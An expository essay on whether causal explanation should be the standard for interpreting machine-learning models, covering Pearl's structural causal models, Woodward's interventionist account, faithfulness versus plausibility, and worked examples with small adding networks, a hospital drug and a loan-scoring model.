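# Causal Explanation as the Standard for Explaining Machine-Learning Models

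## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Many researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with explaining machine-learning models, hold that the best explanation of what a model does is a causal one, an account of what brought its behavior about. Machine-learning models are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and credit scoring. They acquire their abilities by training on examples, and no programmer has written down the steps that lead from an input to an answer, so researchers try to work them out afterwards.

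Geiger, Potts and Icard wrote in the first version of *Causal Abstraction* (January 2023) that a causal analysis should be the "gold standard" for explaining model behaviour. To support this, they cited *Making Things Happen* (2003), in which the philosopher James Woodward sets out a theory of causal explanation, and "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines" (2019), a seven-page essay by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

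By May 2025, when the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper, it had eleven authors and a milder opening. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) write that "for many purposes the paradigm of explanation is causal explanation", with the same two citations. A gold standard is what every other explanation is measured against, whereas a paradigm is a central example, and "for many purposes" allows that some purposes may call for something else. A non-causal explanation as good as any causal one would therefore count against the 2023 wording but not the 2025 wording.

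Both versions add that "not just any causal explanation" will do, because a list of every arithmetical operation in a model is causal but teaches people little. The 2025 text says the explanation should provide an understanding of the principles behind the model's behaviour that can guide what people do. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, gives one reason in passing for wanting a causal explanation: people organise their knowledge of the world in "the language of cause and effect".

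### Neural networks in outline

The models in question are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, which may stand for the brightness of pixels, the figures on a loan application or the words of a sentence. Each unit in the first layer (a "neuron", though the likeness to a brain cell is loose) multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a unit with three inputs the whole operation is

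a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the fixed function. The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. The next layer takes these activations as its own inputs and does the same again, and so on until the last layer produces the output. In a finished network the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change every time.

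Training sets the weights, which usually begin as random numbers. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. A large language model is a network of this kind with billions of weights or more, and its output is a probability for each possible next piece of text.

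A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a much smaller example, a network that correctly adds three numbers. It has three inputs, one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three units, and a single output. Given 1, 3 and 5, it returns 9. Several different explanations of why it returned 9 would all be true.

### Four things one might want explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave these terms their modern use in 1948. Hempel held that to explain something is to deduce it from true premises that include a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts a counterexample in which one can deduce the height of a flagpole from its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, even though the shadow does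 not explain the height. Wesley Salmon and others concluded that an explanation has to cite causes, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse.

Philosophers of science set aside other uses of the word "explain", such as explaining what a word means, how to bake a pie, or why a decision was the right one. The last use is the most likely to cause trouble with AI models. Showing that a model's answer is correct justifies the answer, but the justification may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it.

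Even genuine "why" questions about the same model can have different explananda. Suppose a bank uses a neural network that scores each loan application between 0 and 1 and refuses any that score under 0.5. A refused applicant wants to know why their application scored 0.31. The explanandum is then one output, and the explanans may be something peculiar to the case, such as a mistyped income. A regulator may ask why the network refuses self-employed people more often than employees with the same earnings. That explanandum is a general pattern of behaviour, which no single application can explain.

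Third, an engineer might ask what steps the network takes to get from the figures on the form to a score. The explanandum is now the internal process, and the answer has to mention the network's units and what they compute. Finally, someone may ask how the network came to work that way. Perhaps the bank's old records contained few self-employed borrowers, and those few had defaulted. This explanans lies in the training and its data, outside the finished network. Two different training histories could in principle produce the same weights, so inspecting the weights alone might never answer this last question.

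According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Salmon drew a related distinction for science in general, between the part of an explanation that traces an event's causal history and the part that describes the internal causes that make the event what it is. The question about training belongs with the first part, and the question about internal steps is closer to the second.

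All four explananda can be studied causally. Researchers study a cause experimentally by intervening, which means setting one thing directly and observing what changes as a result. The Stanford AI Lab post describes interventions that delete or alter features of the input, overwrite activations inside the network, or change the statistics of the training data. A request to explain a model causally therefore needs to specify which explanandum is meant. The 2025 wording of the claim concerns why a model makes the predictions it does. This most directly covers single outputs and general patterns, which researchers would explain by examining the model's internal process.

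The post also lists questions that lead people to want explanations, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to deploy. Strictly speaking, these are yes-or-no questions that can be answered without an explanation. But they concern how the model will behave on untried inputs, and explaining a general pattern can help with that in a way that explaining one output usually can't.

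### Behavioural and mechanistic explanation

A behavioural explanation uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The researcher feeds the network many inputs and describes how the outputs depend on them. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, defines the field's aim as finding the components "whose activations are causally responsible for specific behaviors". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), earlier work often looked for the parts of an input, or the neurons, that correlate with an output, while mechanistic work looks for the internal computations that produce it.

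The network that adds three numbers shows what the extra access can reveal. Two invented sets of weights both give the right total for any three positive numbers. In the first network, each hidden unit copies one input. In the second, unit A adds the first two inputs, unit B copies the third, and unit C does nothing because all its weights are zero. In both networks, the output unit adds the three activations.

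| Input: 1, 3, 5 | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Second network | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

No test that looks only at outputs for positive inputs can tell these two apart. "It returned 9 because the inputs were 1, 3 and 5 and it adds its inputs" is true of both, while "It returned 9 because one unit had computed 1 + 3 and another had carried the 5" is true only of the second. Medicine has the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works.

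The trial does establish a cause, though, and a behavioural study of a model can too, because changing a network's input and recording the new output is an intervention. The Stanford AI Lab post treats purely behavioural methods as causal analyses with two variables, the input and the output. An explanation can therefore be causal without being mechanistic. The 2026 overview defines mechanistic explanations as causal, so the "gold standard" claim would be trivial if it covered only those, but it is substantial when applied to explanations of model behaviour in general.

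Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Geiger and colleagues cite Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's argument that "mechanistic interpretability" often signals membership of a particular community within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Geiger and colleagues use the term in the narrower technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe also identify, to mean the causal analysis of a model's internal mechanisms.

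*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the contrast with behavioural work "at best, misleading". A mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour, and researchers who alter a network's internals normally judge the effect by how the output changes. Behavioural study can also reveal new phenomena and catalogue which of their features need explaining. In the loan case, somebody has to notice the pattern of refusals among the self-employed before anyone can look for the units that produce it. The distinction is still useful for recording what evidence an explanation rests on.

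### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model can persuade people and be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". Faithfulness can also be described without assuming that models reason, as how closely an explanation matches what happens inside the model.

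Suppose the bank sends the applicant with the score of 0.31 a note saying, "Your debts are too high for your income." The applicant does have large debts, and any loan officer would find the reason sensible. An engineer then sets the debts on the form to zero and runs the network again, but the score stays at 0.31. When the engineer restores the debts and changes only the postcode, the score rises to 0.74. The note described the applicant's finances correctly but gave the wrong reason for the network's score. Someone who believed it might spend two years paying off the debts, apply again from the same address and be refused again.

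An explanation of a model can be wrong without anyone having lied. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common design in which a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a verbal explanation of a model's output. This component learns to produce what a person would say, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to what the first model did. The design therefore favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

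An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. A complete printout of the loan network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful, but few applicants would get anything from it. A faithful explanation of a bad decision describes the bad process that led to it, so people may find the explanation poor. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as persuasiveness, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful, and they regard deliberately pursuing it in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

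Geiger and colleagues also warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to a model's internal workings. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They are optimistic about testing for it because researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, is more cautious. It describes a model's decision-making process as not directly observable, and the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem. The two positions are closer than they sound, because although every activation in the loan network can be read, no single number is labelled "distrust of this postcode", and researchers have to infer from the numbers a process that a person could describe. They therefore rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, each with its own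 assumptions, and the thesis reports that the results can vary across tasks and models.

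## Pearl's account: causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl developed a notation for writing down causal questions and, given enough information, calculating the answers. It starts from the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines this model as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model accounts for; a function for each of those, which computes its value from background variables and other variables in the model; and a probability for every combination of background values. The background variables stand for differences between cases that the model doesn't account for, such as a patient's constitution.

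The functions work in one direction only. In algebra, y = x + 2 means the same as x = y − 2, but in a causal model y ← x + 2 is an assignment, so changing x changes y while changing y leaves x unchanged. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) remarks that only a few decades ago scientists could not write an equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

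### Seeing and setting

Take an invented hospital with three variables. Z is 1 if a patient's illness is severe and 0 if it is mild, X is 1 if the patient takes a certain drug, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. The functions are

Z ← U₁

X ← Z if U₂ ≤ 8, and 1 − Z otherwise

Y ← 1 if U₃ + X ≥ 3 + 5Z, and 0 otherwise

U₁ is the toss of a fair coin (0 or 1), and U₂ and U₃ are independent whole numbers from 1 to 10, each equally likely. In words, half the patients are severely ill, and doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. U₃ is the patient's resilience. A mildly ill patient needs 3 points to recover, a severely ill patient needs 8, and the drug is worth one point. The recovery rates follow:

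| Illness | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 90% |
| Severe | 30% | 40% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points both for severely ill patients and for the rest, but it looks harmful in the hospital's records because only 50% of the patients who took it recovered, compared with 70% of those who did not. Severity is a common cause, affecting both who takes the drug and who recovers. Since 80% of the patients who took the drug were severely ill, their recovery rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%.

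To find the drug's effect, Pearl replaces the function for X with a constant and leaves everything else in the model alone. He writes this replacement as do(X = 1), and the "do" is known as the do-operator. X no longer depends on Z, so half of the people taking the drug are now severely ill, as in the hospital as a whole. The probability of recovery given do(X = 1) is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%, and given do(X = 0) it is 55%. A randomised trial makes the same change physically, by using chance to assign the drug. (Woodward's definition of an intervention instead lays down how an outside change has to reach X.)

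A common cause can also make a drug look more effective than it is. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the people who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps only patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and those patients tend to have the symptom for which doctors prescribe it.

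### Three rungs

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder. An associational question asks what one thing indicates about another, such as how likely recovery is among patients who took the drug. An interventional question asks what would happen if somebody set a variable, such as by giving the drug to everyone. A counterfactual question asks how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a patient who went without the drug and did not recover would have recovered with it. Pearl puts "Why?" questions on the counterfactual rung.

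Someone who can answer the questions on a higher rung can answer those below it, but not the other way around. Suppose the hospital's records show only who took the drug and who recovered. The model above fits these records, but so does a rival model in which severity has no effect, chance alone determines who takes the drug, and the drug cuts recovery from 70% to 50%. The two models predict different recovery rates if everyone took the drug (65% in the original model, 50% in the rival), but no number of such records could show which model is right.

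Further knowledge sometimes closes the gap. If the hospital also records severity, and severity really is the only common cause, an analyst can take the recovery rate of drug-takers within each group and average the two rates by the size of the groups. The formula is

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

with the sum running over both values of z, and it gives 65% without any experiment. Pearl derives the same formula with gender in place of severity. He adds that the data in such a case can neither support nor refute the assumptions about what causes what, so the estimate is only as good as those assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out exactly when information from a lower rung is enough to answer a higher question and when no method could do it.

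### Computing a counterfactual

The three steps in Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals are abduction, action and prediction. They can be applied, for example, to a severely ill patient who went without the drug and did not recover.

Abduction infers the background conditions from what happened. Without the drug, a severely ill patient recovers if her resilience is 8 or more. This patient did not recover, so her resilience must be between 1 and 7, with each value equally likely. The action step sets X to 1. Prediction then recomputes Y using the resilience values that remain after abduction. With the drug, she would have needed a resilience of at least 7. Only one of the seven remaining values meets that threshold, so the chance that the drug would have saved her is 1/7, or about 14%. Skipping abduction would have given 40%, the rate for severely ill patients in general, because it would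 have ignored the evidence from her failure to recover that she was less resilient than most of them.

Even a perfect trial would not have revealed the 14%. Suppose that severe patients without the drug still recover at a resilience of 8 or more, but those with it recover at 4 or less. The recovery rates are still 30% and 40%, so every trial would give the same results. But for the patient who died untreated, four of the seven possible values now lead to recovery, so the chance is 57%. The drug now also kills every severe patient who would have recovered without it, whereas in the original version it harms nobody. A trial cannot distinguish the two versions because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, and, as Pearl notes, nobody can rerun the trial on the same people without the treatment.

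Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the hospital example is typical. For almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one rung are not enough to answer every question on the next. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the extra information needed to answer interventional questions. This can grow with the square of the number of variables, even in simple models with only yes-or-no variables and even with unlimited observational data.

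These results apply to people who have data but do not know the functions. Bareinboim and colleagues mention in a footnote that scientists who do know the mechanisms can calculate any causal fact. Scientists are unlikely to have this knowledge in most of medicine and economics, but they normally have it for neural networks.

### What Pearl says about explaining models

In *The Seven Tools* (2019), Pearl argues that causal modelling can overcome three obstacles that machine learning faces: systems adapt poorly to new circumstances, cannot explain their predictions, and lack an understanding of cause and effect. The paper is more technical than the separate essay from the same year that Geiger and colleagues cite.

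However, none of the seven tools is a method for explaining a trained model. The nearest is mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of X on Y passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl calls finding the intermediate mechanism "essential for generating explanations" and says that this requires counterfactuals. In his conclusion, he adds that causal methods can carry over to machine-learning tasks where opacity and explainability are critical, but he gives no example. Throughout, he is describing a causal model of the environment, which a learning system would use to answer "what if" questions about the world, and he does not discuss weights or activations.

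The article therefore supports part of what researchers want from it. It gives reasons to think that "why" questions are causal, and that answering them involves finding what lies between a cause and its effect. But it does not argue that a causal analysis is the best explanation of a network's behaviour, or compare causal explanations with any other kind, so it supports the "gold standard" wording of 2023 only weakly. It gives better support to the milder wording of 2025.

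By 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied mediation analysis to language models and found that a small set of neurons carried much of the effect behind gender bias, as Geiger, Potts and Icard describe in the first version of *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023).

### A trained network as a causal model

A neural network fits the definition of a causal model without any adjustment. Take the adding network in which unit A sums the first two inputs. For positive inputs, its functions are

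A ← x₁ + x₂, B ← x₃, C ← 0, output ← A + B + C

Together with the three inputs, these make a causal model with seven variables. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write out a network with thirteen variables in the same way and give every weight. They also count feeding the network an input as an intervention on variables that have no causes inside the model.

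For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intervention do(A = 10) replaces the 4 that unit A would have computed, and the output becomes 10 + 5 = 15. In the other adding network, where each unit copies one input, the same intervention gives 10 + 3 + 5 = 18. A single intervention on a hidden unit can therefore distinguish two networks that produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

The difference between seeing and setting also arises inside a network. Suppose we add a unit D that copies the first input and has a weight of zero in the calculation of the output. Over many random inputs, a high activation in D will tend to go with a high output, because the first input feeds into both. But setting D to 1,000 doesn't change the output. The first input is the common cause, as severity was in the hospital example. The zero weight is easy to see in this tiny network, but in a network with billions of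 weights, researchers usually have to intervene to find out whether a unit affects the output.

A network's weights and input fully determine its activations. Language models usually introduce randomness afterwards, when a program picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities the network has computed. The random draw is then a background variable, and a counterfactual about a particular text has to keep it fixed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats the draw as adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The method infers which random numbers could have led to the observed text, then intervenes on the model and regenerates the text with the same numbers. Comparing the original and regenerated texts showed that common techniques for altering a model's behaviour have considerable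 side effects.

For exact answers, *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) recommends recording the random values during generation, which makes the inference unnecessary. Without a record, the result depends on assumptions about how the draw works, much as the dead patient's chances depended on assumptions about how the drug worked.

### Matching claims to evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the ladder to judge interpretability research. They think researchers often word their conclusions as if their evidence came from a higher rung than it did. Their main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

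On the rung of association, a researcher records the activations at some layer for many prompts and finds that they predict whether the model refuses. This shows that a separate program can decode refusal from the layer, but not that the model uses the information. Joshi and colleagues cite research on BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers can identify parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, but when Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

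On the interventional rung, the researcher overwrites the layer's activations and the model refuses more often. This supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Other parts of the network might also produce refusals, so the researcher has not yet found *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). On the counterfactual rung, the researcher asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer holds for that run and may not extend to any other prompt.

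The paper then compares what researchers hope to conclude from three common methods with what the evidence supports. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large set. Automatic description uses a language model to describe when a feature is active. Circuit discovery looks for a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour.

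| Method | Hoped-for conclusion | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | The features reconstruct the activations economically (association) |
| Automatic description | The feature corresponds to the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text (association) |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) |

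Joshi and colleagues place all three hoped-for conclusions on the counterfactual rung. It is questionable whether uniqueness belongs there, because it does not concern what would have happened in a particular case. They themselves write in an appendix that mistaking *a* circuit for *the* circuit is a failure to rule out alternatives and is unrelated to the rungs.

The classification affects a pilot study in the same paper, which examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The coding counted "the circuit" and "encodes" as counterfactual language, and treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the share to 47%. Language models did most of the coding, and agreement among seven of them was only moderate. The figure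 roughly measures how papers are worded, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer a question. Pearl uses the word for the formula that yields the answer from data. In the hospital example, the drug's effect is the difference between do(X = 1) and do(X = 0), which is plus 10 points. The difference in the records, minus 20 points, is another estimand, so collecting more records would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Similarly, training a better classifier on activations measures more precisely what information can be decoded from them, but does not show whether the model uses that information.

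An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The untreated patient's chance of recovery is not identifiable from trials, because 14% and 57% both fit. Even evidence from the right rung can fail to identify an estimand, since several circuits may respond identically to every intervention a researcher has tried. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a method has found anything, because automatic descriptions can score highly even on features from a network with random weights, according to research that Joshi and colleagues cite.

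### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

Joshi and colleagues also write that claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt, under an intervention nobody performed, "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is puzzling, because a researcher can perform the intervention and, unlike with the patient, repeatedly run the network on the same input.

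The paper gives the example of a language model that receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". What would it have output if its activations at layer 5 had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in"? Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, carries out the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction. For activations, though, the network's own weights supply that model. Abduction has nothing to infer, because the prompt and the weights fix every activation, and prediction consists of running the remaining layers. The answer is known in advance because, in the paper's notation, each layer depends only on the one before it, so replacing the whole of layer 5 must produce whatever the network outputs for the Colosseum prompt. The same would happen at any other layer, so this counterfactual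 cannot be used to find where the network handles location.

The warning is reasonable for variables that stand for concepts. Researchers usually want to know what the model would have output if it had represented the tower as being in Rome, with everything else about the run unchanged. The tower's represented location is not one of the network's activations, and the weights contain no function for it. To ask the question, a researcher has to propose an alignment map, which matches the network's internal states to values of the concept. Different maps can lead to different answers.

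A third adding network, for example, computes x₁ + x₂ twice, in units A and A′, and outputs ½A + ½A′ + B. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, what it would have returned if its sum of the first two numbers had been 10 depends on which units represent that sum. If A alone does, setting it to 10 gives 5 + 2 + 5 = 12. If A and A′ do so together, setting both to 10 gives 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Both calculations are exact, and A and A′ are always equal on ordinary inputs, so observing the network gives no reason to prefer either map.

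Joshi and colleagues want "controlled supervision", meaning data in which one concept varies while others stay fixed. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, a method may recover only a mixture of the two. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching amounts to a true counterfactual. Patching gives a true counterfactual for the activations themselves if the input and any random draws stay the same. It gives one for a concept only if the alignment map is right, and knowing every weight in the network does not guarantee that.

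## Woodward's account: explanation as answering what-if questions

Researchers can use Pearl's models to calculate what an intervention would do, but the models don't establish why this information should explain anything. The philosopher James Woodward answers that people explain an outcome by showing how it would have been different if something else had been different.

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in some background circumstances. This criterion is easy to meet, since one change to X that alters Y in one set of circumstances is enough. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) gives the example of tickling, which causes laughter even though tickling someone in a coma has no effect. X and Y can be anything that takes at least two values, so a gardener's failure to water a plant can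 cause the plant's death. Some rival theories deny this because they require energy or another physical quantity to pass from cause to effect.

### What counts as an intervention

Woodward describes an intervention on X as an outside cause, I, that changes X in the right way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he lists four conditions that this cause must meet before we can use it to test whether X causes Y.

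First, the intervention I must be the only thing that determines X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. An economist who gives people random sums of money to study the effects of income doesn't meet this condition, because the recipients' wages still affect their income. Researchers call this kind of change a soft intervention, and they can still learn from it.

Second, the intervention (I) must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect it to work. Giving them the drug caused their recovery even though the drug itself had no effect.

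Third, the causes of I must not affect Y except through X. Falling atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. If someone watches the pressure and moves the barometer's needle to match, low readings will still precede storms, even though moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

Fourth, the intervention I must leave the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y. A hospital would break this rule if it moved every patient on a new drug to a quieter ward, since the quiet might help them recover. The ward is also a route that bypasses the drug, so the second and fourth conditions overlap. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) gives an earlier version of the conditions that also excludes coincidences, such as a trial in which the younger patients all happen to get the drug.

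A natural event with the right causal history also counts as an intervention, even if no person causes it. Scientists call such events natural experiments.

### From causes to explanations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal explanation of an outcome's value needs a true causal generalisation that links the outcome to its causes, and initial conditions (the actual values of those causes) from which the outcome follows. The generalisation must also show how the outcome would change if those conditions changed.

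Hempel's deductions from laws already met the first two requirements. Woodward added the requirement that an explanation answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions (what-if questions). In 1997, he held that answering a range of them is necessary and sufficient for a successful explanation.

His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law gives the field of a single point of charge. By adding up the contributions from every short piece of the wire, a physicist can derive the strength of the whole field:

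E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. Coulomb's law also gives the field that would result from twisting the wire into a circle or replacing it with a sphere. Whether the wire is copper or iron makes no difference, so the metal has no place in the explanation.

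Wesley Salmon described a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the outcome follows from a true generalisation and a fact about the man. But he would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they fail Woodward's test as an explanation. Because the pills do prevent pregnancy when fertile women take them, Franklin-Hall's version of Woodward's account requires the causal generalisation to be true of the individual in question. The bank's note to the refused loan applicant fails for the same reason as the pills, because removing the debts did not change the score.

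The flagpole takes a little more work. If h is the height of the pole and θ is the angle of the sun above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ

A 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45°. A 12-metre pole would cast a 12-metre shadow at the same angle, and if the sun were at 30°, the original pole would cast a shadow of about 17 metres. The pole's height and the sun's angle explain the shadow's length because changing either one would change it.

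Rearranging the formula gives h = s × tan θ, which correctly calculates the pole's height from the length of its shadow. However, someone could shorten the shadow by shining a bright lamp on its far end, and the pole would still be 10 metres tall. Sawing two metres off the pole would shorten both, but this isn't a proper intervention for testing the shadow's effect on the height, because the saw changes the height directly. No proper intervention on the shadow changes the height, so the shadow doesn't explain it.

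### Invariance

A causal generalisation is invariant under an intervention if it still holds when that intervention changes the cause. Hooke's law gives the force with which a stretched spring pulls back:

F = −kX

where X is the extension, k measures the stiffness of the spring, and the minus sign shows that the force opposes the stretching. If k is 200 newtons per metre, stretching the spring by 5 centimetres produces a force of 10 newtons, and stretching it by 10 centimetres produces 20. Stretching it by a metre may break it, and then the formula no longer applies. Newton's law of gravitation,

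F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

holds for a far wider range of masses (m₁ and m₂) and distances (r), although it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

Hooke's law and the law of gravitation both explain, but the law of gravitation answers more what-if questions. Critics object that judging explanations by how many such questions they answer would always favour the most detailed description available. Woodward reserves the term "law of nature" for generalisations with very wide invariance, so on his view Hooke's "law" can explain without being one. This view suits neural networks as well as biology and economics, which have few laws. A formula describing how one bank's network treats income is not a law of nature, and it may fail for incomes far larger than any in the training data, but it could still explain a score.

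Every generalisation is stable under some changes. Woodward's example is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes", which remains true whatever the weather. But putting a penny in the pocket wouldn't turn it into a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't explain why a coin is a dime. An explanatory generalisation must hold under at least some interventions on the supposed cause.

### How Woodward differs from Pearl

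In *Critical Notice* (2003), Woodward called Pearl's book *Causality* "easily one of the most important and creative books" he had read on the subject. Pearl clarified his own notion of an intervention in his *Reply to Woodward* (2003). They agree that a causal claim concerns what would happen under interventions, and that correlation alone does not settle it. They differ mainly in how they define an intervention.

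Pearl's do-operator changes only the function for X, so it takes for granted the function through which X affects Y. Woodward wants to use interventions to explain what it means for X to cause Y, so he avoids assuming anything about that relationship. His conditions for an intervention concern only how X is changed and what else the change affects. An experimenter can therefore check them without a model of how X affects Y.

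Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. Pearl's basic quantity is the outcome under a single setting, such as the hospital's recovery rate if everyone takes the drug. Woodward prefers the difference in outcome between two settings, because it separates the drug's contribution from those of other causes.

Pearl is mainly interested in inference, such as whether the hospital's records are enough to estimate the drug's effect, while Woodward is mainly interested in what causal claims mean and why they explain. Woodward accepts that people can learn about causes without experimenting, but he thinks they are still learning what an intervention would do.

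There is also disagreement about what makes an intervention "possible". In Pearl's formal theory, one can set any variable to any value without describing a process that would do it. Woodward calls this a "setting" intervention and contrasts it with the stricter view that an intervention has to be possible in some meaningful sense. Suppose a variable records whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard. On the setting view, switching the value from kitten to lizard changes the animal from warm-blooded to cold-blooded, so being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. On the stricter view, this is not a causal claim, because nobody has a coherent idea of what changing a kitten into a lizard would be. Pearl himself sometimes seems to require more than setting. He writes that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe, because nothing remains outside it to intervene.

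Neither Pearl nor Woodward reduces causation to something non-causal. Pearl takes the idea of a causal mechanism as basic, and Woodward uses the word "cause" throughout his conditions. Peter Menzies and Huw Price attempted a reduction by defining causes in terms of what a free agent could bring about. But a person who watches the air pressure and moves the barometer's needle to match may be acting freely, and the needle still doesn't cause the storm.

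Interpretability papers probably cite the two accounts together because they complement each other. With Pearl's account, researchers can treat a network as a causal model and work out what changing an activation would do. Woodward's gives them a reason to regard the result as explanatory, which Pearl's article on the seven tools does not provide.

Woodward's support for a causal "gold standard" is limited, however. In his 1997 paper, he assumes without argument that all explanation is causal in a "suitably broad" sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts like his can allow for non-causal explanations. His theory specifies what a causal explanation has to do, which is enough to support the 2025 wording ("for many purposes") but not the 2023 wording.

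### Objections and replies

Woodward's account is circular, since it defines causes by interventions and interventions by causes. He accepts that it therefore cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but he denies that this makes it useless. To find out whether a change to X is an intervention, a researcher needs to know where the change came from and what else affects Y, but not whether X causes Y. If researchers had to know that first, they could not learn it from a randomised trial. Woodward argues that statistical methods similarly combine probabilities with some causal information to reach further causal conclusions, and he cites Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out". The account is not empty either, because it has different implications from rival theories in cases such as the gardener.

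Other philosophers want to know what makes a claim about an unperformed intervention true. The claim "If I dropped this bottle, it would fall" seems to need something in the world to make it true, and they have proposed powers, dispositions and laws of nature. Woodward replies that gravitational theory explains why the bottle would fall, and that no further, specifically metaphysical explanation is necessary. Some metaphysicians regard this as a serious omission. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, also leaves open whether an account based on laws and mechanisms might better capture what causal claims mean. The dispute has little practical effect on the study of neural networks, where the weights determine what each change would do and a researcher can usually make the change and observe the result.

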